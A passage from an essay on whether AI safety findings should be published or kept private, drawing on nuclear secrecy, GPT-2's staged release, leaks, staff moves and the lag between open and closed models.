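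Katja Grace, who studied Szilárd's efforts for MIRI, was similarly cautious. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that his secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because Germany was far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein calls the campaign a modest success. He thinks its most important result was the system for reviewing papers, which developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Its creators expected the system to be temporary, but much of the secrecy outlasted the war.

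The bombing of Hiroshima then revealed the most useful fact, that a bomb would work. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, told President Truman that the secret lay mainly in the details of construction and manufacture. He added that the United States couldn't keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

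With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Secrecy was only one reason for the delay, because the Soviets also had to find uranium and build factories. AI developers need chips and data centres to train a leading model, but a rival that already has them may be able to use a new training method within weeks.

### GPT-2 and staged release

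In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. It published a paper and a small version, then released larger versions over the following months. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the release of the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

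*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. This gave the company time to study the risks and benefits of each model size before it released the next. It also worked with outside researchers during the delay.

Other groups soon built their own versions. Shevlane and Dafoe describe one that students at Brown University released that August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model since February. Withholding the model had therefore delayed teams with enough skill and computing power by at most about six months. Less skilled people may have had to wait until someone released a finished version.

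OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains why the company released the full model in November. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI also found that people could adapt GPT-2 for misuse and that its text was hard to detect, but it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of such evidence could mean that the original fears were exaggerated or that the delay helped.

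OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 a "test case" for developers of future models, and at least two other groups adopted similar staged releases. But the test concerned misuse of a finished model, not acceleration. OpenAI had already described in its February paper how it built GPT-2 and what a larger language model could do, so withholding the weights did little to slow capabilities researchers down. A laboratory that fears acceleration would have to withhold the method. The GPT-2 case does suggest how quickly capable teams can reproduce a result once they have a description of the method and know that it works.

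OpenAI's reasoning model o1 shows that a partial description may be enough for others to reproduce a result. OpenAI announced that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning but kept most details secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its training method. The o1 announcement had shown that the approach was worth pursuing, but DeepSeek was already working on related methods and might have succeeded anyway.

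### Leaks and staff moves

Controlled access becomes riskier as more people learn the secret. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking it each month, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given month is 3% for six people and 26% for 60. In the expected-value model, a larger group therefore raises l, the share of harm that remains under controlled access.

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Weights are easy to copy exactly, whereas a method shared only by word of mouth spreads more slowly and often loses details.

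Staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them, as they did with RLHF. California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Companies can sue former staff who take trade secrets, but engineers still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge may save a new employer months.

### Who can use a finding first?

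Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for deciding whether publication helps attackers more than defenders considers five factors. Each has a counterpart for accidental acceleration:

| Question about misuse | Counterpart for a safety finding |
|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Would capabilities teams soon discover it or hear about it? |
| Can attackers understand and apply it? | Can capabilities teams use it now, or does it need years of development? |
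| Will publication lead more people to look for a defence? | Will more safety researchers build on it? |
| Is an effective defence possible? | Can the finding actually make systems safer? |
| Can the defence reach everyone who needs it? | Will developers adopt it, and what will it cost them? |

When someone publishes a software flaw, the manufacturer can send every user a fix. A safety finding usually spreads less easily, because each developer has to test it and build it into its own systems. The finding may not provide protection until every developer has done this, but a single capabilities team can use it to advance the frontier.

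The order in which teams can use a finding matters most when time is short. Suppose a dangerous system is 12 months away and others will discover a finding in ten months if its owner keeps it secret. Capabilities teams need two months to use the finding once they learn about it, and safety teams need eight. If the owner keeps it secret, outside safety teams won't be ready until month 18, which is too late. If the owner publishes now, they will be ready in month eight. But capabilities teams can start using the finding in month two, and if they bring the system forward by more than four months, the safety teams will still be too late.

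Whether findings can be held back depends on their type. A safety team can quickly add a probe that detects harmful requests, while a capabilities team may have no use for it. A cheaper way to train models can go straight into the next training run. Basic insights may take much longer to have an effect. Researchers used the work on induction heads to design H3 within a year, but about four years passed before Kimi K3, which uses a descendant of that design, came close to the frontier. Six months of secrecy would have made little difference to such a slow process unless it had also delayed all the later steps.

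### Openness and the race between developers

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers openness as a general policy. Sharing science and code can speed up progress because developers repeat less of one another's work. It can also reduce investment because a company earns less from discoveries its rivals can use for free. Bostrom thinks the short-term effects of more openness are mostly good, but finds the long-term effects harder to judge.

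He worries most about competition around the time advanced AI arrives. Openness about science and code keeps developers close together, so one that pauses to work on safety may quickly lose its lead. He considers openness about safety measures plausibly beneficial. Both judgements apply to a finding that improves safety as well as capabilities, and his analysis doesn't determine which should prevail.

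The longer a company can keep its advances secret, the larger its lead. Suppose a company makes an advance worth one month of progress every two months and is otherwise equal to its rivals. If it can keep each advance private for six months, it always has about three that its rivals lack, so it stays about three months ahead. If its secrets last only two months, its lead shrinks to one month, which leaves it less time to pause for safety work.

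### How quickly AI advances spread

The best current evidence on how quickly AI advances spread is the gap between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the most capable open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

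Estimates of how far open models lag depend on what researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. The newsletter Interconnects puts the general gap at roughly three to seven months since R1, but warns that standard tests run models in simple setups rather than in the coding tools that developers train them to use. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but notes that private tests may exaggerate it if hosting companies run the open models badly.

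The lag between models is only a rough guide to how long an idea stays private. If a company discovers a method in January and releases a model that uses it in July, and an open model matches that model in November, the lag is four months, but the method may have stayed secret for ten. A competitor could also match the model without learning the method, by using more computing power or by training on the closed model's answers.

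The lag can also be longer than the time a method stays secret. If a developer finds a method in January and a rival hires an engineer who reveals it in February, the method stayed secret for only a month, even if the rival can't get enough chips to use it until November. Other closed developers may learn a method sooner than open ones do, because they can hire from one another and have more computing power. The open-model figure doesn't measure how soon they learn it, even though the leading closed developers are the rivals most likely to bring dangerous AI closer.

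Findings can also differ widely from the average in how long they stay private. A prompt that users can discover by chance may become public in days, while a training method that takes expensive experiments to find may stay private for years. A laboratory could estimate these times better by recording when it makes each private finding and when others publish something equivalent. This record would still leave out rivals that know of a finding but don't disclose it.
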